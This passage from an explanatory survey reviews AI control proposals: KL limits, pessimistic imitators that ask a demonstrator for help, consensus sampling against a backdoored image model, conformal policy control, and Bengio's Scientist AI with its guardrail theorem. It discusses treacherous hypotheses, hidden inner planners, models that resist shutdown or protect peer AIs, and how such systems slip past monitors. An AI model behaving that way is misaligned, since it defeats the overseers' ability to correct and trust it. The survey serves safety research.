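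The KL divergence would then keep growing after the switch. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 actions. If the imitator, having seen the earlier actions, gives each next one a probability of 0.99, the KL divergence for the whole plan is about 10 nats. If each probability is 0.5, it is about 693 nats. A strong optimiser limited to staying close to a weak imitator would therefore add to the divergence with every clever action, unless it found a bad policy that was also easy to predict. The teacher's silence was such a policy, and there may be more harmful ones, such as copying the same command over and over.

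This protection weakens as imitators improve. A better imitator identifies a strategy sooner and predicts the rest of it more confidently, so continuing the strategy adds less KL divergence. If an organisation upgraded its reference model but kept the same KL limit, the limit could permit plans it used to exclude.

It is also unclear whether networks favour short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen treat Solomonoff-style agents as an idealisation of the simplicity bias in large networks, and cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 in support. A general bias towards simple functions makes it more plausible that a network gives some probability to simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show how much it gives to a sudden switch to reward-seeking at the start of 2027. That probability might be much smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or much larger if the training text contains many stories about machines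 that behave this way.

Developers can't simply use training to remove the reference model's open-mindedness. Training for reward amplifies behaviour that the reference model already gives some probability to, so a reference model that ruled out everything unfamiliar would leave very little for that training to improve. The paper instead proposes a different kind of imitator, which asks for help where its leading hypotheses disagree.

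Another possible repair draws on research into adversarial examples in image recognition, which these results resemble. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Classifiers are somewhat harder to fool when they combine evidence from several scales, and a KL penalty might be harder to exploit if it did the same. A conversation made up of silences looks acceptable one token at a time, but a summary of it would look very odd. However, applying the same imitator to summaries adds nothing, because the divergence between two distributions over summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the distributions over full texts. Developers would need to train a second imitator on summaries of real conversations, and its errors would have to differ from the first one's.

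The theorem also assumes that the agent has an exact utility function for every situation, while the imitator must infer what people would do. Real systems may lack this advantage, because a trained policy learns from a limited set of rewards, much as an imitator learns from a limited set of demonstrations. After an unprecedented event, the policy's estimate of what earns reward may be just as uncertain, and it may continue to behave as it did in training instead of devising a takeover. Its predictions about the world are uncertain for the same reason. Theorem 1 uses expected utility under the agent's own predictions, which come from the same kind of mixture as the imitator's, so a plan that the agent rates as nearly optimal could fail when it is tried.

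The strength of this objection depends on the reward. A reward model trained on people's opinions of chatbot answers probably generalises no better than an imitator of the same people. But a checkmate, a program that passes its tests and a cured patient are easy to recognise, even when the steps that led to them are unfamiliar. A system that has learned to pursue such results still has a definite goal in situations where no demonstrator has acted, which is where the imitator's probabilities are least reliable.

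## The case for a cautious imitator that asks for help

When an ordinary imitator is unsure what a person would do, it still divides all of its probability among the possible actions, and a strong optimiser can exploit the probability given to actions the person wouldn't take. An imitator could instead leave some probability unassigned and let the person decide that fraction of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that does this and proved several theorems about it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022).

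### One mistake in a world that never resets

Most theory about imitation assumes that the imitator acts in episodes of T steps and that the world resets after each one. Mistakes can compound even within an episode, because one error can put the imitator in a situation the demonstrator never got into, where it is more likely to err again. An imitator with an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's own situations can make up to about T²ε errors per episode. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 100,000 allows up to about 10 errors, compared with 0.01 if mistakes didn't compound.

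Restarting at least limits the damage to one episode. A driving program that gets a new car after every crash can learn this way, but one with a single car can't. Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a program that imitates a sales representative emailing clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and a simulation would miss much of what real clients want.

Their imitator therefore learns while it acts, with no separate training phase, and the demonstrator is available throughout. At first the imitator asks the demonstrator to act most of the time, and it asks less often as it learns.

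### The minimum rule

The pessimistic imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses by current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
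2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
3. Add up these probabilities, and ask the demonstrator to choose with whatever probability is left over.

In this invented example, α is 0.15.

| | Weight | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
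| Bayesian imitator | | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Hypothesis 2 stays because its weight, 0.3, is more than 0.15 × 0.9. Hypothesis 3 would need a weight of 0.15 × 1 but has only 0.1, so the imitator ignores it.

Suppose hypothesis 1 is correct, so the demonstrator never takes action C. The Bayesian imitator takes it 13% of the time, and the pessimistic imitator never does. With the pessimistic imitator, action B becomes slightly more common, rising from the demonstrator's 10% to 12%. The imitator takes B by itself 10% of the time. It asks for help 20% of the time, and the demonstrator chooses B in a tenth of those cases, which adds the other 2%. In general, if the pessimistic imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator.

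If hypothesis 3 is correct, the pessimistic imitator also fails, since it takes A or B 80% of the time when the demonstrator would always take C. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps hypothesis 3 in the set. No action then has positive probability under all three hypotheses, so the imitator always asks for help. A smaller α protects against more possibilities but makes the imitator ask for help more often.

A hypothesis kept in the set can lower an action's probability but never raise it. This deals with the reward-seeking twins that make a KL limit toward an ordinary Bayesian imitator ineffective. As long as the set includes the true hypothesis, a twin can make the imitator ask for help unnecessarily, but can't make it more likely to seek reward.

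### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis stays in the set. Let w be its prior weight and δ the tolerated probability of failure. If α is below δ·w, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. To drop out, its posterior weight would have to fall below α, which requires data at least w/α times as probable under the average of all hypotheses as under the true one. When the data come from the true hypothesis, the probability that they ever become so misleading is at most α/w. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million.

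The second theorem concerns the questions. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| possible actions, then

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum runs over all future time, so θₜ has to shrink, but the imitator may still ask infinitely many questions. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking. The theorem uses cubes because the imitator learns only from the demonstrator's choices, so asking less often also slows its learning.

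As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, the imitator's behaviour also converges to the demonstrator's. The KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator over t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero. Ordinary imitation training controls only the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator.

The last theorem limits how likely an event can be under the imitator if it would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. It applies to any event, and nobody has to specify how bad the event is. However, the limit is extremely loose. It falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability for the event is below exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)), where s is the bound on the sum of cubes. Even with two actions, a prior weight of one half and α = 0.005, over 100 steps, that means a probability below about 10⁻⁹²³⁰. Events that are impossible under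 the demonstrator stay impossible under the imitator, but the theorem gives no useful limit for events that are merely rare.

In practice the imitator can do much better than its bounds. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each of four features, such as a Michelin star, she decides at random whether to ask for it, using probabilities that suit the client. A client quits if there is strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered 531,441 hypotheses about her, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of client requests, and no client quit. If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although that sum could not have exceeded 32,768, the number of steps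 in a run.

The simulation also shows how cautious the rule is. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading hypothesis assigned one recommendation a probability of 0.22. The imitator assigned it 0.11 because of a rival hypothesis with a weight of about one in four million.

These results depend on conditions that a real project might not meet. The true demonstrator has to be among the hypotheses, and the designers need a good estimate of its prior weight to set α. Cohen and colleagues call these the main weaknesses of their results, and concede that no computational model of a person will be exactly right. The later theorems also assume that the world responds identically to the imitator and the demonstrator, which would be false if, for example, a client disliked dealing with machines. Finally, the demonstrator must be available to answer and must know what to do, since the imitator copies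 her mistakes.

### Limiting an optimiser with the cautious imitator

The same design can serve as a reference model for a policy trained for reward. Write ρ_α for the pessimistic imitator and τ for the demonstrator. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the minimum can't exceed it, so for every action a

ρ_α(a) ≤ τ(a), and therefore log( π(a)/ρ_α(a) ) ≥ log( π(a)/τ(a) )

Averaging over actions from π gives KL(π||ρ_α) ≥ KL(π||τ).

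Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is thus within 10 nats of the demonstrator, whom developers could not otherwise use as a reference. If the demonstrator never deletes the ledger, ρ_α gives deletion a probability of zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from ρ_α can delete it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes limiting divergence from a pessimistic imitator as the right way to use a KL limit when developers have only an approximation of the policy they trust. This rules out any action the demonstrator might never take, whereas an ordinary KL limit rules out only actions the demonstrator is known never to take.

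However, the optimiser has to be free to refuse to act. In the example above, the pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8. A policy that always acts diverges from it by at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per step, whichever actions it chooses, so a budget of 10 nats would last for at most 44 steps. If two leading hypotheses had no action in common, the divergence would be infinite. Developers can let the policy refuse with the same probability as the imitator asks for help, and give unfinished tasks a utility of zero so that the policy acts whenever the divergence limit allows. Ideally, a person takes over when the policy refuses.

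Requests for help also add up over long texts. If the imitator asks at 1% of tokens, a person has to step in about ten times in a 1,000-token answer, and fewer than one answer in 20,000 is completed without help. Like any limit that keeps a model close to a human demonstrator, this one restricts useful originality. The hope is for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, and the paper offers no route to the best possible performance.

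Nobody can run the method on a realistic problem. If the hypotheses are all programs that run in linear time, the calculation is possible in principle, but a computer would have to weigh far too many programs. The paper reports no experiment with a pessimistic reference model because nobody has found a practical way to build one.

### How many questions it takes

With α tied to w, the bound on the number of questions grows as the fourth power of 1/w, so halving the prior weight multiplies the bound by 16. Any precise description of a person would have a tiny prior weight. Developers can raise the weight of the true hypothesis by letting the imitator watch the demonstrator before it starts acting, since each surprising action rules out many wrong hypotheses. This works well if most wrong hypotheses make wrong predictions early.

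The imitator might still need to ask many questions in the cases that matter for safety. Cohen announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and Paul Christiano replied with a hard case. Suppose that N hypotheses have equal weight, only one is right, and N decisions lie ahead. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The imitator can never tell whether the lone dissenter is right, so it has to ask every time. It therefore asks N questions, which equals 1/w, where w is the starting weight of the right hypothesis.

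Vanessa Kosoy sketched a scheme that needs fewer questions in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, for a demonstrator who behaves predictably and chooses between two actions. It assumes that all the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most m. The imitator acts if every surviving hypothesis agrees, or if one option leads the other by more than m, since malign hypotheses can't be responsible for such a lead. Otherwise it asks. While the total surviving weight is much larger than m, it asks only when the two options have nearly equal weight, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. The total number of questions is roughly log(1/m) + m/w. With m at 1% and w at 0.1%, that is about 17, compared with 1,000 in Christiano's case.

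Christiano accepted this for predictable demonstrators, but thought the ratio m/w could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A full model of a person might take a trillion bits to describe, and a treacherous model that took 100 bits fewer would not be surprising. Cohen expected the treacherous model to take more bits, because it has to compute both what the person would do and when to betray them. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it.

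Cohen's better argument is that the number of questions depends on how the weight is distributed. One question is enough to expose a single treacherous hypothesis, even if it has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the truth. The number becomes unmanageable only if the weight is divided among a vast number of hypotheses that betray at different moments. Cohen expected the betrayals to cluster at the same few important moments, while Christiano thought competent hypotheses would avoid any moment when the imitator was likely to ask. Nobody can list these hypotheses, so the number of questions remains unknown.

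Some assumption about the demonstrator is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard online methods can learn, the rate of questions and the algorithm's shortfall compared with the mentor both approach zero over time. A later algorithm, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), uses unfamiliarity as well as disagreement as a reason to ask. It asks whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took the proposed action.

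### Ensembles that act on agreement

The obvious approximation is to train several imitators and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues review robotics and driving experiments that used this and similar methods, all in environments that could be restarted. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) handed control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, or when the imitator's action was too far from the demonstrator's, and found that this made the imitator more robust. Other researchers trained a separate model to predict the imitator's errors and asked for help when the predicted error was high.

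However, a small ensemble of networks is a poor substitute for the full set of leading hypotheses. Networks trained on the same data may all miss the same possibility, and if their predictions then agree, the imitator won't ask for help. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* therefore does not endorse using ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities.

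Asking for help is also essential to the rule. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a "consensus" ensemble that takes the lowest probability any model gives each text, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one model gives three texts probabilities of 0.999, 0 and 0.001, and another gives them 0, 0.999 and 0.001. The minimums are 0, 0 and 0.001, so after rescaling the ensemble always produces the third text, even though both models gave it a probability of only 0.001. The pessimistic imitator would instead ask for help 99.9% of the time.

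Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe an algorithm that can decline to answer. It uses k models, at least s of which are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it and calculates the probability of that output under each model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains.

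With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the minimum rule, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking a question. In general, the algorithm's probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever counts as harmful. The proof requires enough safe models, but not a correct hypothesis about a demonstrator. It also doesn't require anyone to recognise harm by inspecting outputs, which matters for hidden messages and deliberately planted security flaws.

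The algorithm abstains less often when the safe models give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, it abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50. But at R = 50 the risk can be 50 times that of the safe models.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in images that looked just as ordinary. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same model and overlapped perfectly, while the third gave all its probability to its own images. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden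 numbers could be as high as 12%.

The output distributions of separately trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. The method is therefore more promising for yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas than for essays. It also depends on the models failing independently. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models to defeat it, but some prompts already get past the safety training of many models at once.

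*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes a variant that never abstains. The variant records how readily the algorithm accepts outputs after failed attempts and tries to identify which models are unsafe for a given task. Never abstaining increases risk, because Kalai and colleagues prove that their rule gives the best trade-off between risk and abstention. If a single attempt produces an accepted output only once in 1,000 times, repeating it until an output is accepted can produce 1,000 times the safe models' risk. A variant could do better only with extra information about which models to trust.

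### Limits calibrated on a safe policy

Another approximation starts from a policy that developers have already run, and measures how far they can depart from it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit an optimised policy π to

π_β(a) ∝ min( π(a), β·ρ(a) )

where ρ is the safe policy. The cap β works much like a quantilizer's 1/q, and the method offers an answer to the question of how to set it. The developer states a tolerated rate of violations and supplies a record of the safe policy's actions, with a note of which ones broke a rule. For any β, the method can estimate the new policy's violation rate by giving more weight to the recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. It starts with a very small β, raises it gradually and stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerated rate. Simply choosing the most aggressive β that looked safe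 would favour values whose risk the data happened to understate.

The average violation rate is then at most the tolerated rate plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one recorded example were different. This guarantee assumes exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic task that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the task's constraints. The calibrated limit controlled this rate. Moderate limits, with tolerated rates above 60%, led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

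This approach avoids the gap between imitator and demonstrator because it uses a record of the reference model's own behaviour. But it can control only failures that someone can recognise and that are common enough to measure. The guarantee holds on average over situations, and it can fail if the situations change after calibration. Because the method allows for the possibility that the next action is a violation, it would estimate a risk of about one in 1,000 for the safe policy itself even if none of 1,000 recorded actions were violations. To certify a rate of one in a billion, developers would need about a billion recorded actions.

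## The case for honest prediction instead of imitation

Quantilizers, KL limits and cautious imitators all use human behaviour as the standard of safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that standard in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which names imitation and reward maximisation as the two main ways an AI could come to protect itself against its operators. People want to stay alive, and they deceive one another when it helps them, so a model that learns to continue their text may learn to act on the same motives. Bengio and his colleagues think even ordinary human motives would be dangerous in a system that communicates much faster than people and can run many copies of itself.

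The evidence that imitation has this effect is still thin. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitation could explain peer preservation, in which a model breaks safety rules to protect another AI. Breaking those rules doesn't help with the user's task, but it resembles human loyalty. They don't test this explanation against others, such as training that rewards agents for cooperating.

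Scientist AI is a proposed alternative to imitation that predicts what is true instead of what people would say. The 2025 proposal described it without equations and presented it as an aid to scientists, a check on AI agents and a tool for safety research. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added formal definitions and a safety theorem.

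### Separating claims from facts

The first stage turns every source into true records. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and when and where. Most sources become communication acts by default. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a true record of what the society claimed in 2025, instead of a false record about the Earth.

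Suppose somebody asks whether a new sleeping pill damages the liver. In this invented case, the sources become the following records:

| Source | Record |
|---|---|
| The company's press release | Communication act: the company stated on 3 March that the pill is safe |
| Ten news sites that repeat it | Ten communication acts, each with a site and a date |
| Blood tests from a trial | Factual observation: the measured enzyme levels |

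None of these records settles whether the pill is safe, so the design adds "the pill is safe" as an unobserved statement. Whenever a record contains a claim, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it. A single fact can explain both the measurements and many people's claims, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to make good use of these unobserved statements.

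The paper specifies what the labelling has to achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also assumes that the unobserved statement "the pill is safe" keeps its ordinary meaning and doesn't come to mean "people say the pill is safe". It argues that a wrong meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. This is plausible for the pill, because the blood tests can contradict the company's claims. It is less convincing for questions such as whether a politician meant to mislead voters, where nearly all the evidence is claims. The paper treats the assumption as something to test, for example by asking matched questions about what is true and what people say.

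### Predicting what is true

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to answer queries. Write Q(y | x) for the probability it gives to statement y in context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the set of n labelled records and P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world, intended to favour those with short descriptions. The training objective J is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every query.

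For the pill, suppose the prior probability of liver damage is 10%. The company would call the pill safe with probability 0.95 if it were harmful and 0.99 if it weren't, so its statement is almost worthless as evidence. The news sites would repeat the press release either way. The blood tests are six times as likely if the pill is harmful. The odds of harm are therefore

(0.1/0.9) × (0.95/0.99) × 6 = 0.64

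which is a probability of 39%.

A text imitator predicts how a text would continue, not whether the pill is safe. If eleven of the twelve pages about the pill call it safe, and the imitator weights each page equally, it will continue "The pill is" with "safe" 92% of the time. It would do better after the opening words of a careful medical review, but then its answer depends on whose text it seems to be continuing.

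The Predictor can also answer more slowly, with help from a second model called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might matter, such as "the patients in the trial drank heavily", and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. If it gives heavy drinking a probability of 30%, and liver damage from the pill a probability of 16% with heavy drinking and 49% without, the weighted average is again 39%. Training penalises answers that don't fit together in this way. People can also inspect the proposed statements.

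The difference between prediction and imitation matters more when the text is about the AI itself. If an operator writes that the system will be switched off tonight, a text imitator continues the conversation as some character would, and many characters in human writing would plead or scheme. The Predictor gives a probability that the shutdown will happen. In its records, stories about machines that resisted appear as facts about what certain authors wrote.

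But the Predictor still has to understand human motives. Bengio and colleagues argue that it loses none of a language model's predictive ability, since one can ask it how likely each next word is in a given document. Anyone who sampled from those answers would have a text imitator again, with whatever motives it copies. In their 2025 proposal, they warn that the Predictor would also become part of an agent if somebody repeatedly asked it what to do to reach a goal, acted on the answer and fed the result back in.

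### Training without feedback from consequences

Training must also never favour a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers, a rule the paper calls consequence-invariant training. The rule covers rewards, penalties and the choice among saved versions of the network. A company that kept the version whose forecasts led to the best results for its customers would break the rule, even if it never trained on those results directly. Developers may record what happened after deployment and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

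Ordinary pretraining satisfies the informal version of this rule because the text is fixed beforehand, but training on human ratings doesn't, since it rewards answers for their effect on the rater. Scientist AI therefore differs from a pretrained language model in its labelling of sources and from a chatbot trained for reward in its consequence-invariance.

The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. If training is consequence-invariant, rearranging possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities must not change how training treats the corresponding Predictors. A training process that favoured one future over an equally probable one would fail this test.

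The paper gives the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where publishing a forecast changes the odds of the next move. The setup is symmetrical around zero, so if a consequence-invariant Predictor's forecasts lean upwards at −3, they must lean downwards equally at 3. Such a Predictor can't steer the number towards 5 from both −3 and 3, because its forecasts would have to lean upwards at both. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Outsiders also can't easily check the property by observing a finished Predictor's answers.

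### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can make itself true. The 2025 proposal gives the example of an election forecast that influences the result, and suggests predicting what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect. That removes any benefit from manipulation, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

The 2026 paper handles the problem in two steps. The Predictor learns to treat the publication of a forecast as an action with effects, so it can estimate what would happen if a particular number q were published. Separate software, the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that stays correct after publication:

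q = Q( y | x, publish q )

More than one forecast can be accurate when publishing it affects the outcome. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 5% if the published forecast is below 50%, and with probability 90% otherwise, because a high forecast will make depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% are then both accurate, and whoever picks one largely decides whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of serious harm.

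Sometimes no forecast can match the risk that follows from publishing it. Suppose a forecast of at least 50% for an epidemic leads to precautions that cut the risk to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves the risk at 80%. The scaffold can then publish the number with the smallest error, which is just under 50%.

This is a good answer to the worry that the Predictor would secretly choose the future it prefers. But the system still influences events, and its influence now depends on rules that somebody has to write.

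### Withholding dangerous answers

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm H that the designers specify. The guardrail compares the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1−p)), with and without the release, and withholds the answer if the increase is at least α.

For the pill, H might be that 1,000 patients suffer serious harm because they stop taking their medication suddenly. If publishing "39%" raises the probability of H from 0.01% to 0.02%, the log-odds increase by 0.69, and with α = 1 the guardrail allows the answer. If publishing it raises the probability to 0.1%, the log-odds increase by 2.3 and the guardrail blocks the answer.

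Because log-odds measure relative change, the same guardrail would release an answer that raised the probability of H from 20% to 35%, an increase of only 0.77 in log-odds. Designers would need a stricter threshold when the risk is already high. The method also relies on silence being the safe option, which may not be true in an emergency.

The guardrail can check another system's actions in the same way. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and fixed thresholds determine whether the agent may proceed.

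### The bound on dangerous Predictors

A guardrail that relies on the Predictor's estimates fails if the Predictor understates harm. With unlimited computation, Q would match the posterior and the problem would disappear, provided the guardrail works well when it uses the posterior. Real training stops before Q matches the posterior, and it might produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. The paper's main theorem, Theorem 5.26, addresses this case.

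The theorem calls a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with always withholding answers. The increase covers the whole deployment and is measured by the posterior P_n. The theorem then groups Predictors into narrow bands with similar values of the training objective J, and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
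- C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step.

For every training step t,

Pr( the Predictor at step t is dangerous ) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Within each band, the initial dangerous fraction is at most R_shell, and the fraction after t steps is at most C_bad times the initial one. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad · R_shell. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1, so it rules out nothing.

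Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra given the assumption about C_bad. As written, that assumption requires only a finite number, which nearly always exists when there are finitely many bands, because no fraction can exceed one. The safety case therefore depends on both quantities being small. The paper gives plausible arguments for this but does not prove it for any particular harm.

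The argument about C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards H, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which would require the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

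An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors, roughly speaking, as a direction in a space with one dimension per query. If the direction is random and 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for H, then on average 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000. The probability that 2% or more falls on them is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

Neither calculation fits a neural network well, because one faulty rule can cause thousands of errors at once. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 within some band has learned that slow changes in a user's mood are harmless. That rule could produce all 10,000 mistakes, so R_shell would be at least about one in 1,000. According to the paper, the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the geometric estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where many Predictors have similar loss. This is the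 weakest point in the safety case, since networks learn by finding rules that apply to many situations.

Measuring R_shell would also be difficult. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them gives no information about the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. This search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it couldn't confirm the claim even if it found none.

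The theorem also requires the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail. Otherwise, accurate Predictors could nearly all be dangerous, and R_shell would be close to one. A limit on each release doesn't guarantee that the posterior is safe. If 1,000 releases each raise the log-odds of H by 0.01 and the effects add up, the odds of H increase by a factor of about 22,000. The paper therefore lists the safety of the whole deployment as a separate condition that developers must check or assume.

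### Hidden planners

A natural objection is that this design could also produce the deceptive network that *Risks from Learned Optimization* described, which predicts well in training and pursues its own goal later. Bengio and colleagues reply that their argument holds whether dangerous answers come from an inner planner or from ordinary error. Either way, the Predictor has to understate harm on the queries where that matters, which makes it dangerous by the theorem's definition. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

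The reply deals with inner planners only if they are rare, which R_shell and C_bad are supposed to establish. Training may not expose an inner planner, because although the paper requires safety questions to make up a fixed share of the training queries, giving false answers to only a tiny fraction of them hardly changes J. An inner planner is also a compact way to coordinate many errors, so calculations that assume independent mistakes are especially misleading in this case.

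Inspecting the Explainer's statements might reveal a planner if its reasoning appears in them. The paper concedes that this inspection could miss beliefs the network never expresses in language. This is part of the wider unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

The posterior poses a different danger because its prior favours short descriptions, like the universal prior in Christiano's argument. A hypothesis that includes a hidden malicious agent might therefore gain a lot of weight. The paper argues that the posterior can describe such an agent without becoming one. If the posterior predicts the harm the agent would cause, the guardrail will estimate a high risk and withhold the answer.

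That works if the hypothesis honestly predicts the harm the agent would cause. But Christiano's manipulators would make their hypothesis predict that a disastrous action is harmless. The posterior would then understate the risk, and the Predictor would count as safe under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem's dependence on the posterior also limits it in more ordinary situations. If the records contain no sign that the pill is deadly with alcohol, an honest Predictor may recommend it, and patients may die even though the Predictor is not dangerous in the theorem's sense. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, as well as deliberate misuse. They also leave hostile queries, interactions among several Predictors and the safety of agents built around a Predictor for later work.

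*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues against the earlier proposal that a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent, and that a guardrail as capable as the agent would make the agent unnecessary. The second point is too strong, since the agent may be cheaper to run or better at producing ideas, which the guardrail then only has to check. The first point remains a serious problem for using Scientist AI to supervise other systems, and the 2026 theorem doesn't address it.

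Scientist AI is still under development. In July 2026 LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation behind the project, announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. In the experiment described on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activations of existing language models (Llama, Olmo and Qwen) at one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence perfectly. Because one of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, the result suggests that a model might be able to detect when it is in training. This is relevant to deceptive networks, but the experiment doesn't test whether labelling sources produces honest predictions.

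A full test would be expensive because the design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, since existing language models have already learned to imitate. The paper suggests that fine-tuning one on labelled data could still provide some evidence about safety and accuracy.

### Whether this conflicts with the defence of imitation

Michael Cohen, who defended pure imitation in work with Hutter, also co-authored both Scientist AI papers. The main claims of the two positions are compatible. Cohen and Hutter claim only that a good imitator probably wouldn't cause extinction, so it might still cause lesser harms that Scientist AI is also meant to avoid. Much of Bengio's concern is about models that developers train for reward after imitation, and Cohen and Hutter's defence doesn't cover those models.

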